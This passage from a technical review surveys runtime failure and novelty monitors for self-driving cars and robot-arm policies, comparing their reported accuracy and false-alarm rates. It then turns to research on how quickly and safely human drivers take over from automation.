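The full method also rewards paths that lead towards the destination. Suppose three models score a tight line through a bend at −1, −2 and −12, and a wider line at −4, −4 and −5. A planner that used only the first model would take the tight line. The robust planner takes the wider one because its worst score is −5, compared with −12 for the tight line. The variance of the scores, which is 24.7 for the tight line and 0.2 for the wider one, also serves as a novelty monitor.

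To test the planner, Filos and colleagues created the CARNOVEL road scenes, which differ from the simulated town in which the models trained. The planner completed 61 of 70 drives through oddly angled turns, 35 of 40 over hills and 21 of 50 at roundabouts. A similar planner with a single model completed 52, 28 and 10. The ensemble did better in each type of scene, but choosing the least bad path does not help much if none of the models can identify a good one. More than half of the ensemble's roundabout drives were still unfinished or included a traffic violation.

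For such cases, Filos and colleagues added a way for the car to request help. When the variance of the chosen path exceeds a threshold, the car requests a path from an expert, follows it and immediately updates its models with the new example. They set the threshold from the variance four seconds before crashes and the share of misses they would accept. In the hardest scenes, success rose with the number of examples. They warn that these updates can cause the models to lose earlier skills and may require many examples.

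The expert in these experiments was the simulator's own autopilot, which responds instantly, whereas a person would need time to look up and understand the scene. Filos and colleagues also assumed that the car always knew its exact position and that a separate controller could follow any chosen path. CARNOVEL therefore tests unfamiliar roads, but not faults such as a slipped camera or worn steering.

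### Features from large vision models

More recent monitors take their features from *vision foundation models*, large networks trained on very broad collections of images. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested four families of these models, with Cityscapes, a standard set of street images, as the familiar data. Their best results came from combining the features with a *normalising flow*, a network g that learns a reversible mapping from the features f of familiar images to a standard bell-shaped distribution N. The density at a new image is

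p(f) = N(g(f)) × |det J|

where the determinant of the matrix of slopes, J, accounts for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f. A low density means that the image is unfamiliar.

The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that this method missed when the threshold flagged 5 per cent of familiar ones. It covers one version each of Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from written descriptions; CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text; and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels.

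| Change from the familiar images | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects lying on the road | 16 | 37 | 54 |
| Artificial objects added to the image | 2 | 43 | 63 |
| Light artificial fog | 36 | 67 | 88 |
| Denser artificial fog | 0 | 21 | 70 |
| Artificial lens flare | 5 | 47 | 80 |
| Artificial rain | 0 | 4 | 37 |
| Real fog | 8 | 4 | 59 |
| Real night | 2 | 23 | 39 |
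| Real rain | 35 | 22 | 67 |
| Real snow | 4 | 3 | 38 |

Grounding DINO performed best overall but missed a third of the images with real rain. It detected all the images with artificial rain, which looks like drops on the lens. Keser and colleagues suggest that such models respond more to faults at the sensor than to changes in the scene. Light fog was much harder to detect than denser fog, as expected when a change begins gradually.

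Older methods, which used the outputs or internal features of a network trained to label street scenes, mostly did badly. One of them, Energy, missed at least 97 per cent of the unfamiliar images in each of the four tests that Keser and colleagues report. GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, missed none of the images with artificial rain and 6 per cent of those with the denser fog, but 94 per cent of those with artificial objects.

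The choice of features can matter more than the formula for distance. For real objects on the road, comparing an image with its nearest neighbours in the street-scene network's features gave an AUROC of 0.68. With CLIP's features, an image's average similarity to all the training images gave 0.94, and its similarity to a single average training image gave 0.93. But broader training did not always help. With one older network design, features learned from a standard set of labelled photographs detected fog better than CLIP's did.

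High scores on these tests may partly reflect how researchers made the images. Software that inserts an artificial object can leave traces that a monitor detects more easily than the object itself. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026) reports fundamental flaws in widely used test sets for spotting unfamiliar objects, a related task. None of the tests in the table covers a turned camera separately from other changes.

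The false-alarm rate is also far too high for direct use. At twenty images a second, a threshold that flags 5 per cent of familiar images raises one false alarm a second on average. Averaging scores over time can reduce the rate, but consecutive images are so alike that false alarms tend to come in runs that averaging does not remove.

### False alarms and missed failures

A monitor can score well on all these detection rates by recognising rain, whether or not the car can drive in it. Stocco and colleagues recorded when each car crashed or left the road, which allows a stricter test. They divided the drives into windows of about three seconds and counted a failure as predicted only if SelfOracle raised an alarm in a window that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The table shows the results for DAVE-2 in unfamiliar conditions with the best autoencoder.

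| | Target of 5% false alarms in sunshine | Target of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted in time | 149 | 107 |
| Failures not predicted in time | 47 | 89 |
| Alarms with no failure to predict | 304 | 183 |

With a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, two-thirds of the alarms were false and a quarter of the failures came without a timely warning. Most of the false alarms probably did detect unfamiliar conditions, since the car was driving in rain, snow, fog or darkness that its training data did not contain, but the car coped with those conditions. The measured false-alarm rate was 4.2 per cent in sunshine, within the target, but rose to 13 per cent in unfamiliar conditions.

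Raising the threshold to meet the 1 per cent target reduced false alarms by 121, but the monitor failed to predict 42 more failures, and 63 per cent of its alarms were still false. Most alarms were false despite an AUROC of 0.90 because safe windows greatly outnumbered those before a failure.

Keser and colleagues' data support the same conclusion for a different task. They ran a network trained on Cityscapes on images of Indian roads and measured how well it labelled each part of the scene. The score was the area where the labelled and true regions overlapped, divided by the total area they covered, averaged over the types of object. The network scored 43.6 per cent on all the images and 49.4 per cent on the quarter that a monitor using Grounding DINO's features ranked as most familiar. The ranking was useful, but the gain is small for discarding three-quarters of the data. If the scores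 averaged simply across images, which is only roughly true, the discarded ones would have scored about 42 per cent. A car that handed over control on all of them would have done so in many scenes that its network labelled nearly as well as the familiar ones.

One way to reduce such alarms is to ignore changes that do not affect the task. *Robustness to out-of-distribution inputs via task-aware generative uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2019) mapped unfamiliar images back to familiar ones before predicting whether a robot would collide. The predictions became uncertain only if parts of the image that mattered for the task changed, so a new billboard, for example, need not cause an alarm. On simulated and real data, this gave a better trade-off between how long a robot could run without help and the share of crashes it avoided. However, the method has to learn which parts of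 the image matter, and it could learn this wrongly.

### Faults that leave the image normal

Worn steering is a harder case, because every image may look normal. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a Mahalanobis monitor is insensitive to faults that leave the overall distribution of states unchanged. Early wear is close to such a fault, since it barely changes where the car drives. A better camera or larger vision model would not help much, because the images are familiar.

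The fault does show in the relation between the steering command and the car's response, and *OOD-RL-Bench* allows a monitor's input to be a whole transition, or a stretch of the drive, in place of a single state. The Mahalanobis formula works here too. Let z₁ be the steering command and z₂ the turn that follows, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of 0.99 when the steering is new. With three-quarters of the gain, a command of 2 produces a turn of 1.5. Neither number is unusual alone, but together they give

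D² = (2² + 1.5² − 2 × 0.99 × 2 × 1.5) / (1 − 0.99²) = 15.6

so D is about 3.9, which is above the 1 per cent threshold of 3.03. On a nearly straight road, a command of 0.2 and a turn of 0.15 give a D of only 0.4. The same worn joint therefore sets off the alarm in a sharp bend and goes unnoticed on a motorway. The monitor also can't tell worn steering from an icy road, which weakens the car's response in much the same way.

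## Experiments with monitors that predict failure from the policy's own behaviour

A novelty monitor does not measure whether the policy can handle unfamiliar conditions. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) had two simulated mobile robots close a box, then changed the box's size and proportions. The policy still succeeded in 41 per cent of attempts, but three monitors that compared camera features with those of earlier successful runs raised an alarm in all of those successful attempts. On another task, pushing a T-shaped block, a monitor of this type did well because unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure.

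Researchers therefore began to monitor what the policy plans to do and what happens inside it while it plans.

### Sentinel

Agia and colleagues built a monitor called Sentinel for *diffusion policies*, which start from random numbers and refine them into a short sequence of movements. Two plans made from the same image can differ and both be good, since an arm can pass an obstacle on either side. Variety among plans is therefore a poor warning sign. Changing sides every half second is a better one, and Sentinel looks for it as follows:

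1. The policy samples a batch of plans from the current image, each covering the next h movements.
2. The robot carries out the first k movements of one plan, and the policy samples a new batch.
3. The old and new plans overlap for h − k movements. The monitor compares the two batches over that stretch, for example with the kernel two-sample formula.
4. It adds the result to a running total and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs in familiar conditions.
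5. Meanwhile, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It judges whether the robot is making progress, and a verdict of failure also raises an alarm.

Agia and colleagues call the comparison of plans STAC, or statistical measures of temporal action consistency. Suppose two plans have a similarity of 1 if they pass the obstacle on the same side and 0 otherwise. If both batches split evenly between left and right, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, although two plans drawn at random would disagree half the time. If every old plan goes left and every new one goes right, it gives 1 + 1 − 2 × 0 = 2. But if the old plans split evenly and the new ones all go left, it gives 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, even though the policy has only settled on one side. Römer, Kobras and colleagues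 (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, criticise STAC for treating such moments as uncertainty.

Of Sentinel's two parts, STAC detects erratic behaviour, while the video judge detects when a robot stalls or moves smoothly but puts an object in the wrong place. The table gives results for erratic failures in the simulated box task and for a real robot pushing a chair to a target position.

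| | STAC | Video judge | Sentinel (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box: failures caught | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| Box: successes without an alarm | 94% | 91% | 87% |
| Chair: failures caught | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chair: successes without an alarm | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Chair: average time of alarm | 9.8 s | 12.9 s | 9.6 s |

In simulated tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, STAC caught only 44 per cent of failures. Adding the video judge raised this to 93 per cent but increased the false-alarm rate by 7 per cent. The judge needed the whole video, because it classified every episode as a failure when given single images. GPT-4o, the model used as the judge in most of these tests, took 14 seconds on average to answer, a delay that may be acceptable when a robot arm has stalled but not when a car is drifting.

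Detecting ten failures out of ten is also compatible with a true detection rate of about 70 per cent. Agia and colleagues list as a limitation that the approach detects failures as they occur, not beforehand, although Agia later described it as detecting "impending failures".

### A failure score from the policy's internal features

The last layer of a VLA policy holds a long list of numbers that summarises the image, the instruction and the movement the policy is about to choose. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, plotted these features and found that failing episodes from different tasks ended up in the same region. They trained a small network to recognise that region. At each step the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and in the simpler of two versions the failure score is the running total. Training requires both failed and successful episodes, but nobody has to mark when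 an episode went wrong.

Because VLA policies receive new instructions all the time, Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on tasks left out of its training. In simulation, the simpler version of SAFE had an AUROC of 0.73 with OpenVLA, 0.73 with π0 and 0.80 with π0-FAST, a variant of π0. With another version of π0 in a second simulator, it reached 0.85. These four scores average 0.78, against 0.74 for the best alternative, which measured the distance to stored features from successful and failed runs. Gu and colleagues also recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a real Franka arm, and SAFE again ranked episodes better than the alternatives did. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

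STAC did less well in these tests. Its AUROC was 0.85 with π0-FAST but 0.48 with π0, and it does not apply to OpenVLA, which plans one movement at a time and so has no overlapping plans. Gu and colleagues sampled only 10 plans per step, compared with 256 in earlier work, because even 10 made π0-FAST take 2.2 times as long. The small sample may explain part of the poor result.

A further problem with scores that add up over an episode is that failed attempts usually last until the time limit, so a long episode is already a sign of failure. On one set of simulated tasks, Jadhav and colleagues calculated that a clock alone would flag every failure with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. They follow Gu and colleagues in counting scores only up to the length of the task's shortest episode, which reduces the clock's AUROC to 0.5. Römer and colleagues also found that adding up scores from the whole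 episode improved accuracy mainly because failures last longer, and that the alarms came late.

### FAIL-Detect and FIPER

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a monitor that learns only from successful runs. It computes a score at every step and compares it with a threshold. Conformal calibration on successful runs sets the threshold, which changes over the episode because a successful robot may look much less certain while inserting a part than while reaching for it.

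They compared nine scores. Some were computed from the planned movements, for instance by measuring how jerky they were, and others from the camera features and the robot's position. logpZO, a novelty monitor, was the most consistent. Like the normalising flow used on street images, it maps familiar observations to a bell curve, and it scores a new one by its squared distance from the centre.

In simulation, Xu and colleagues imitated a knocked camera by moving it up 10 cm in the middle of an episode. On a real two-armed robot, they changed the conditions of two tasks. When the robot had to fold a towel, they crumpled the towel first and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it. When it had to wipe up a spill, they gave it a green towel, although it had trained with white and grey ones. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes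 that do not, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The best-performing score in each test had an average balanced accuracy of about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. These averages somewhat overstate practical performance, because an engineer would have to choose a score before knowing which one does best.

logpZO raised its alarms well before a successful episode would normally have ended. STAC, with 256 plans per step, usually raised them after that point. It also needed 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 or less for logpZO.

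Thresholds set in familiar conditions worked in simulation even after the camera moved. On the real robot, most scores flagged far too many successful runs in changed conditions, and some flagged nearly all of them. Xu and colleagues note that these successes were often slow and jerky and perhaps should count as failures. Calibrating the thresholds on successes from the new conditions helped, but engineers can do that only once they know conditions have changed.

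To reduce such false alarms, Römer and colleagues designed FIPER to raise an alarm only when observations are unfamiliar and plans are uncertain at the same time. They train one network to copy the output of another, which has fixed random weights, on observations from successful runs. The copying error serves as the novelty score because it is larger on observations unlike those in training. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples a batch of plans and calculates the *entropy* of the planned hand positions, which is low when the positions fall into a few tight groups.

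Suppose half the plans put the hand 10 cm to the left and half 10 cm to the right, because there is a cup on each side. The variance is 100 cm², but with bins 1 cm wide the entropy is only ln 2, or 0.7. If the policy has no clear target and its plans spread evenly over the same 20 cm, the variance falls to 33 cm² and the entropy rises to ln 20, or 3.0. A monitor based on variance would therefore give the case with two cups a higher warning score.

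FIPER adds up each score over recent steps and raises an alarm when both sums exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78 per cent, compared with 69 for logpZO and 68 for STAC. Its accuracy ranged from 66 per cent on block sorting to 96 per cent on chair pushing. In the failures it caught, the alarm came on average 30 per cent of the way through the time allowed.

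Requiring both signs greatly reduced false alarms. With the same type of threshold, an alarm on either sign caught every failure but also flagged 95 per cent of successes, while an alarm on both caught 91 per cent of failures and flagged 35 per cent of successes. That false-alarm rate is still far above the targets of 1 to 10 per cent that Römer and colleagues set. The type of threshold that scored best has no conformal guarantee, and no such guarantee would hold in the changed conditions of many test runs. A stricter threshold flagged 16 per cent of successes but caught only 72 per cent of failures, and it caught them later.

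### ReAP and the consequences of an action

All these monitors judge the present situation or the plan itself. A gripper can look perfectly normal just before it knocks over a glass. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, therefore added a forecast of what the planned movements will lead to:

1. A detector learns from successful and failed episodes to turn camera images into a compact summary and a risk between 0 and 1. In failed episodes the training target rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, since nobody has marked when the trouble began.
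2. With the detector frozen, a predictor receives the current summary and the planned movements and learns to output the summary of the image that will follow them.
3. The detector scores the predicted summary in the same way as a real one.
4. An alarm goes off if either the present risk or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold.

Liu and colleagues ran ReAP and earlier monitors on the same simulated episodes. π0.5 and Fast-WAM, another robot policy, performed two-armed tasks from the RoboTwin benchmark. In each cell of the table, the first figure is balanced accuracy and the second is the percentage of a failed episode that had passed at the first alarm, with missed failures counted as 100 per cent.

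| Monitor | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0.5, RoboTwin | Fast-WAM, RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Does not apply | 58%, 24% | 55%, 35% | 51%, 27% |
| logpZO | 53%, 81% | 86%, 45% | 78%, 56% | 56%, 77% |
| FIPER | 81%, 81% | 87%, 52% | 82%, 49% | 60%, 59% |
| SAFE (simpler version) | 69%, 64% | 87%, 38% | 67%, 61% | 56%, 72% |
| ReAP | 77%, 33% | 87%, 40% | 79%, 31% | 78%, 59% |

ReAP is clearly the most accurate monitor only with Fast-WAM. With OpenVLA and π0.5, FIPER is slightly more accurate but raises alarms much later. STAC raises alarms early, but they are of little use because its accuracy is close to guessing. A monitor that works well with one policy can be nearly useless with another, so engineers have to test it on the policy they will deploy.

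On a real robot running π0.5, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71 per cent for folding cloth, 90 for stacking plates and 80 for picking up cubes. Liu and colleagues also report a score that gives less credit for later alarms. Its average implies that alarms for caught failures came, on average, between 18 and 30 per cent of the way through a run. The predictor added 14 milliseconds to each 67-millisecond policy decision.

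The forecast improves detection less than one would expect from the design. With OpenVLA, the time-weighted score was 0.67 for the detector alone, 0.68 for the predictor alone and 0.70 for both. When Liu and colleagues gave the predictor movements from a different episode, its score fell to 0.62, so it does use the planned movements. But it learned the effects of movements on a particular robot, so its forecast may be wrong once a motor weakens.

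These percentages do not show whether alarms come in time. An alarm a third of the way through an episode is early if the robot would have dropped the plate at the halfway point, but late if it had already missed the grasp. In the examples that Gu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues illustrate, many alarms coincide with a visible mishap or follow it, such as an object slipping from the gripper. That is soon enough to stop an arm from wasting another minute, but a lane-keeping car would need the warning before it crossed the line.

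### Monitors that age

SAFE, FIPER and ReAP learn from one policy on one machine in one period, and their developers then freeze them. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav and colleagues examine what happens to such a monitor later and whether it can keep learning from the outcome of each episode. The method, SFF for short, starts with a small network that reads the policy's internal features and predicts failure. After deployment, all its layers stay fixed except the last, which multiplies each of about 130 numbers z by a weight θ and adds up the results. After every episode, SFF chooses the weights that minimise

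Σ over episodes k of [ average over steps of (y_k − θ·z)² ] + a |θ − θ₀|²

Here y_k is 1 if episode k failed and 0 if it succeeded, and θ₀ holds the original weights. The last term anchors the new weights to the old ones while outcomes are few. Suppose there were a single feature, equal to 1 throughout every episode, with an original weight of 0.2 and a = 10. After N episodes with F failures, the new weight would be (F + 2)/(N + 10). Three failures in five episodes would raise it to 0.33, and thirty in fifty to 0.53. (The full method also discounts old episodes very slightly, which made almost no difference.)

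The monitor adjusts its alarm threshold only after the policy succeeds, using a rule that bounds false alarms in the long run however conditions change. When Jadhav and colleagues let the threshold adjust after failures too, correct alarms raised it as if they were false, and the monitor caught only 29 per cent of failures instead of 94 per cent.

The test of SFF used 434 recorded runs of four VLA policies on real SO-101 arms, each labelled by a person as a success or a failure. The monitor learned from 10 runs of one task and followed the remaining runs of that task. The runs then switched to a different task or a new version of the policy, with no signal to the monitor. The table gives AUROC after the switch, comparing only runs of the same task.

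| Policy | Runs | Frozen monitor | Restarted at the switch | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| π0.5 | 120 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| π0 | 149 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 90 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| All four, equally weighted | 434 | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

SFF took time to improve. In the first ten runs after a switch, SFF and the frozen monitor both scored 0.53, but in runs 21 to 30 SFF scored 0.71 and the frozen monitor 0.51. Learning also lowered SFF's score while nothing was changing. Before the switch, SFF averaged 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen monitor and 0.68 for SAFE.

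A change of task is an odd stand-in for ageing, because the robot's operator usually knows when the task changes and could restart the monitor. It may therefore be fairer to compare SFF with the restarted monitor, which it beat by only 0.04. The experiments also used recorded runs, so alarms could not affect what a robot did next.

Gradual faults appear only in the simulated tests, where SmolVLA ran in blocks of 60 episodes with dimmed lights, recoloured objects, a moved camera or worn parts. SFF ranked failures better than the frozen monitor on four of five sets of tests, by 0.02 to 0.05, and showed no clear difference on the fifth. For wear, the estimates rose by 0.03 and 0.05 where the gripper's fingers became slippery and fell by about 0.01 in both sets where every movement was 30 per cent weaker, but these differences are small enough to be chance. A plain novelty monitor that never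 learned from outcomes did better than SFF on one set of tests (0.81 against 0.75) and worse on another (0.66 against 0.74).

In simulation, SFF kept its overall false-alarm rate at 8 to 9 per cent, just under its 10 per cent target. The rate rose to between 19 and 37 per cent when dim light and recoloured objects were combined. One likely reason is that successes became scarce. In one set of tests, 77 per cent of episodes failed under both changes, leaving only about 14 successes in a block of 60 that could move the threshold.

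Levy, Verstaevel and colleagues (2026) studied wear directly in *Continuous Online Fault Detection for Mobile Robots via Adaptive Edge Models*. Jadhav and colleagues describe the detector as a compact model distilled from a larger one and updated by recursive least squares, which corrects a linear model slightly with each new reading. They report that these updates let it recover from mechanical wear that was absent from its training. This suits a detector meant to spot a jammed wheel on an ageing robot, but a detector meant to report the wear itself could adapt to the wear and fail to report it, as could one with an adaptive threshold.

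### What an AUROC near 0.65 means for an operator

An AUROC of 0.656 means that a failing run scores higher than a successful one about two-thirds of the time. To estimate alarm rates from this, we can assume that the scores of failing and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Failures caught with 10% false alarms | False alarms needed to catch 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|
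| 0.536 (frozen, after a switch) | 12% | 88% |
| 0.656 (SFF, after a switch) | 24% | 76% |
| 0.78 (SAFE, new tasks) | 42% | 58% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 30% |

Suppose a robot arm makes 100 attempts a day and 20 fail. With the threshold set so that 10 per cent of successful attempts trigger a false alarm, SFF would raise about 13 alarms, 5 of them correct, and miss 15 failures. The frozen monitor would catch two or three failures. SFF might be worth having if an alarm only brings up a camera view on a supervisor's screen, since an attempt that sets it off is nearly twice as likely to fail as an average one, but it could not replace the supervisor. If only one attempt in 100 failed, about 98 per cent of SFF's alarms would be false.

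The real recordings do not show whether SFF could hold the false-alarm rate at 10 per cent. Each monitor had five runs for calibration, too few for that target, so Jadhav and colleagues aimed for 50 per cent and reported no false-alarm rate for the real arms.

### Rare, late and dangerous outcomes

SFF learns quickly because robot arms fail often and each attempt is labelled a success or failure within about a minute. Jadhav and colleagues tested it with degraded feedback. On the real runs, AUROC fell by 0.06 when half the outcomes were missing, which is about half of SFF's advantage over the frozen monitor. It fell by 0.02 when every outcome arrived five episodes late, and by 0.04 when a fifth of the outcomes were reversed. In simulation, where outcomes were more plentiful, missing and late outcomes made no clear difference, but wrong ones still did some harm.

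Road crashes are much rarer than the failures in these experiments. If one drive in 10,000 ended in a crash, a monitor would need about 100,000 drives to learn from ten crashes, and the car's camera mount or steering could change several times in that time. Pooling drives from many cars would supply crashes faster, but it would mix data from cars whose cameras and steering have aged differently.

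Dangerous outcomes are also hard to observe because a driver who takes over after an alarm prevents them. Jadhav and colleagues simulated a compromise in which the robot continued after a random half of its alarms and the monitor learned nothing from the other half. This lowered AUROC by at most 0.02. The experiment is reasonable with a robot arm and a towel, but nobody could let a car continue after half of its crash warnings.

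A car's monitor would have to learn from events milder than crashes, such as a wheel touching the lane line or a driver's sudden correction, which are common enough to learn from. ARMADA and similar systems for robot arms already turn alarms and human corrections into training data. A monitor trained this way would predict lane touches and corrections, so it would help prevent crashes only to the extent that crashes and these milder events have the same causes.

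## Experiments on people taking over from automation

A timely alarm helps only if the person who receives it can take control and drive safely. Engineers faced this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits long before cars could steer themselves.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating the easy parts of a job can make the remaining parts harder. Designers automate what they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, including most abnormal conditions. The operator then has to handle those conditions without the practice that routine work used to provide.

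An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. Bainbridge noted that this skill fades without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when. An expert who has spent months watching a screen may therefore control the plant like a beginner when taking over. Something is usually wrong with the plant by then, so the task requires more skill than normal. Similarly, the driver of a car with worn steering must learn how far to turn the wheel while the car is already running wide.

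An operator who has only been watching also knows less about the current situation. Bainbridge described manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a person who must act at once has no time to do this.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, which raises the problem of who will notice when an alarm fails. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a fault by compensating for its effects until they are out of control, much as the lane-keeping policy hides the first loss of steering gain.

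Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, practice in simulators, and fully automatic responses to failures that develop within seconds. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. Bainbridge based most of this on reasoning about industrial plants, supported by other people's studies. People who use driving automation only on motorways still drive by hand elsewhere, so their skills may fade more slowly than a plant operator's, but they can lose track of surrounding traffic within a single trip.

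### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure *takeover time* from the car's request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver first intervenes with the steering wheel, a pedal or a button. The *time budget* is how long the driver has before the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what it can do.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The table shows how much various conditions changed the average takeover time in comparisons within the same experiment.

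| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | 6 or more |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s | 6 or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | 5 or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | 5 or fewer |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | 6 or more |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | 5 or fewer |
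| A request of any kind instead of none | −0.58 s | 6 or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | 6 or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s | 5 or fewer |

Age had no clear effect on takeover times. The effect of the time budget suggests that many of these times reflect choice as much as ability, since drivers given more time check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over. In the experiment with the longest average takeover time, the request came with a 60-second countdown.

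Crashes depend on the slowest responses, which may not be apparent from an average. Zhang and colleagues point out that experimenters left out of their averages any participants who never reacted, and they consider their own analysis unsuitable for deciding what time budget is safe.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how much takeover times varied between drivers when nothing was urgent. Twenty-six people either read a newspaper or monitored the automation, and took control when the car prompted them. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), the simulated speed was 70 miles per hour, requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, and takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The car would travel about 800 metres during the slowest one. Drivers who were reading took longer than those monitoring the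 automation, and their times varied more. With requests so frequent, surprise can hardly explain the variation. The slow drivers might have responded faster in an emergency, but a car designed for a three-second handover would still have to cope with people like them.

### A two-second warning at 30 metres per second

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) warns its driver 2 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle, which is then 30 × 2 = 60 m away. In the table, the driver brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, as soon as the takeover time has passed.

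| Takeover time | Distance covered before braking | Distance left | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instant response) | 0 m | 60 m | Stops after 56 m |
| 0.69 s (shortest average in any condition) | 21 m | 39 m | 16 m/s |
| 1.14 s (average with a 3-second budget) | 34 m | 26 m | 22 m/s |
| 2.25 s (average in urgent conditions) | 68 m | None | 30 m/s |
| 2.72 s (average over all conditions) | 82 m | None | 30 m/s |

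The 1.14 seconds comes from an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise. It is probably the fairest comparison because people hurry when they have to. Even with that reaction time, the car hits the obstacle at nearly 80 km/h. A driver who took the overall average of 2.72 seconds would travel 82 m before braking and another 56 m while braking, so they would need 138 m, or 4.6 seconds of warning, to stop in time. Steering around the obstacle may take less distance, but the driver first has to check that the next lane is free.

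In *Tunneled In* (2017), 30 people were playing a game on a tablet when the automation abruptly shut off 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a bend. The paper concluded that drivers occupied with such a task need more time to take over.

Some real cars give even less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two in situations their lane-keeping could not handle. One requested a takeover on average 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. At 30 m/s, the cars would travel 17 m and 14 m in those times. No average takeover time in the meta-analysis was that short, so drivers of these cars have to notice the problem before the request.

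### From touching the controls to driving well

Drivers can have their hands back on the steering wheel before they understand the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and separates physical readiness, such as returning the hands to the wheel, from the first deliberate input. Researchers commonly detect that input when the wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 per cent. Drivers take about as long to become physically ready in one situation as in another, possibly because the response is largely reflexive, so this time is a poor measure of how hard a particular takeover is.

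A driver's first deliberate input after taking over can also be a bad one. Zhang and colleagues mention several experiments in which drivers under time pressure or heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, drivers had 4 or 5 seconds' warning at speeds from 60 to 100 km/h. Their perception, decisions and control recovered gradually after the takeover, and faster in some drivers than in others.

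Liang and colleagues therefore add a buffer to the takeover time. In the experiments they compared, the recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to take over and had another 6 seconds before the car reached the limit. At 30 m/s, a car travels 260 m in those 8.65 seconds, more than four times the distance in the worked example. In one experiment, which tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds, collisions stayed below the chosen threshold only when the buffer was at least 4 seconds.

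On real roads too, danger can keep growing after a driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the *time to collision* (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. The median time to resolve the conflict was 2.1 seconds, and an estimated quarter of conflicts lasted more than five seconds.

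Part of the reason is that time to collision starts to rise only when the car decelerates, relative to the one ahead, at more than c²/s, where s is the gap and c is the closing speed. With a gap of 40 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, that threshold is 2.5 m/s². A driver who then brakes at 1 m/s² behind a car moving at constant speed has taken over, but the time to collision keeps falling.

These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and about two-thirds of those who braked or steered began before the automation switched off. People tend to intervene when a conflict is already growing, so the falling margins do not show that the takeovers made matters worse. A simulator allows a fairer comparison with ordinary driving. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to hazards later and with less time to collision when supervising the automation than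 when driving manually.

### Seeing the hazard and not acting

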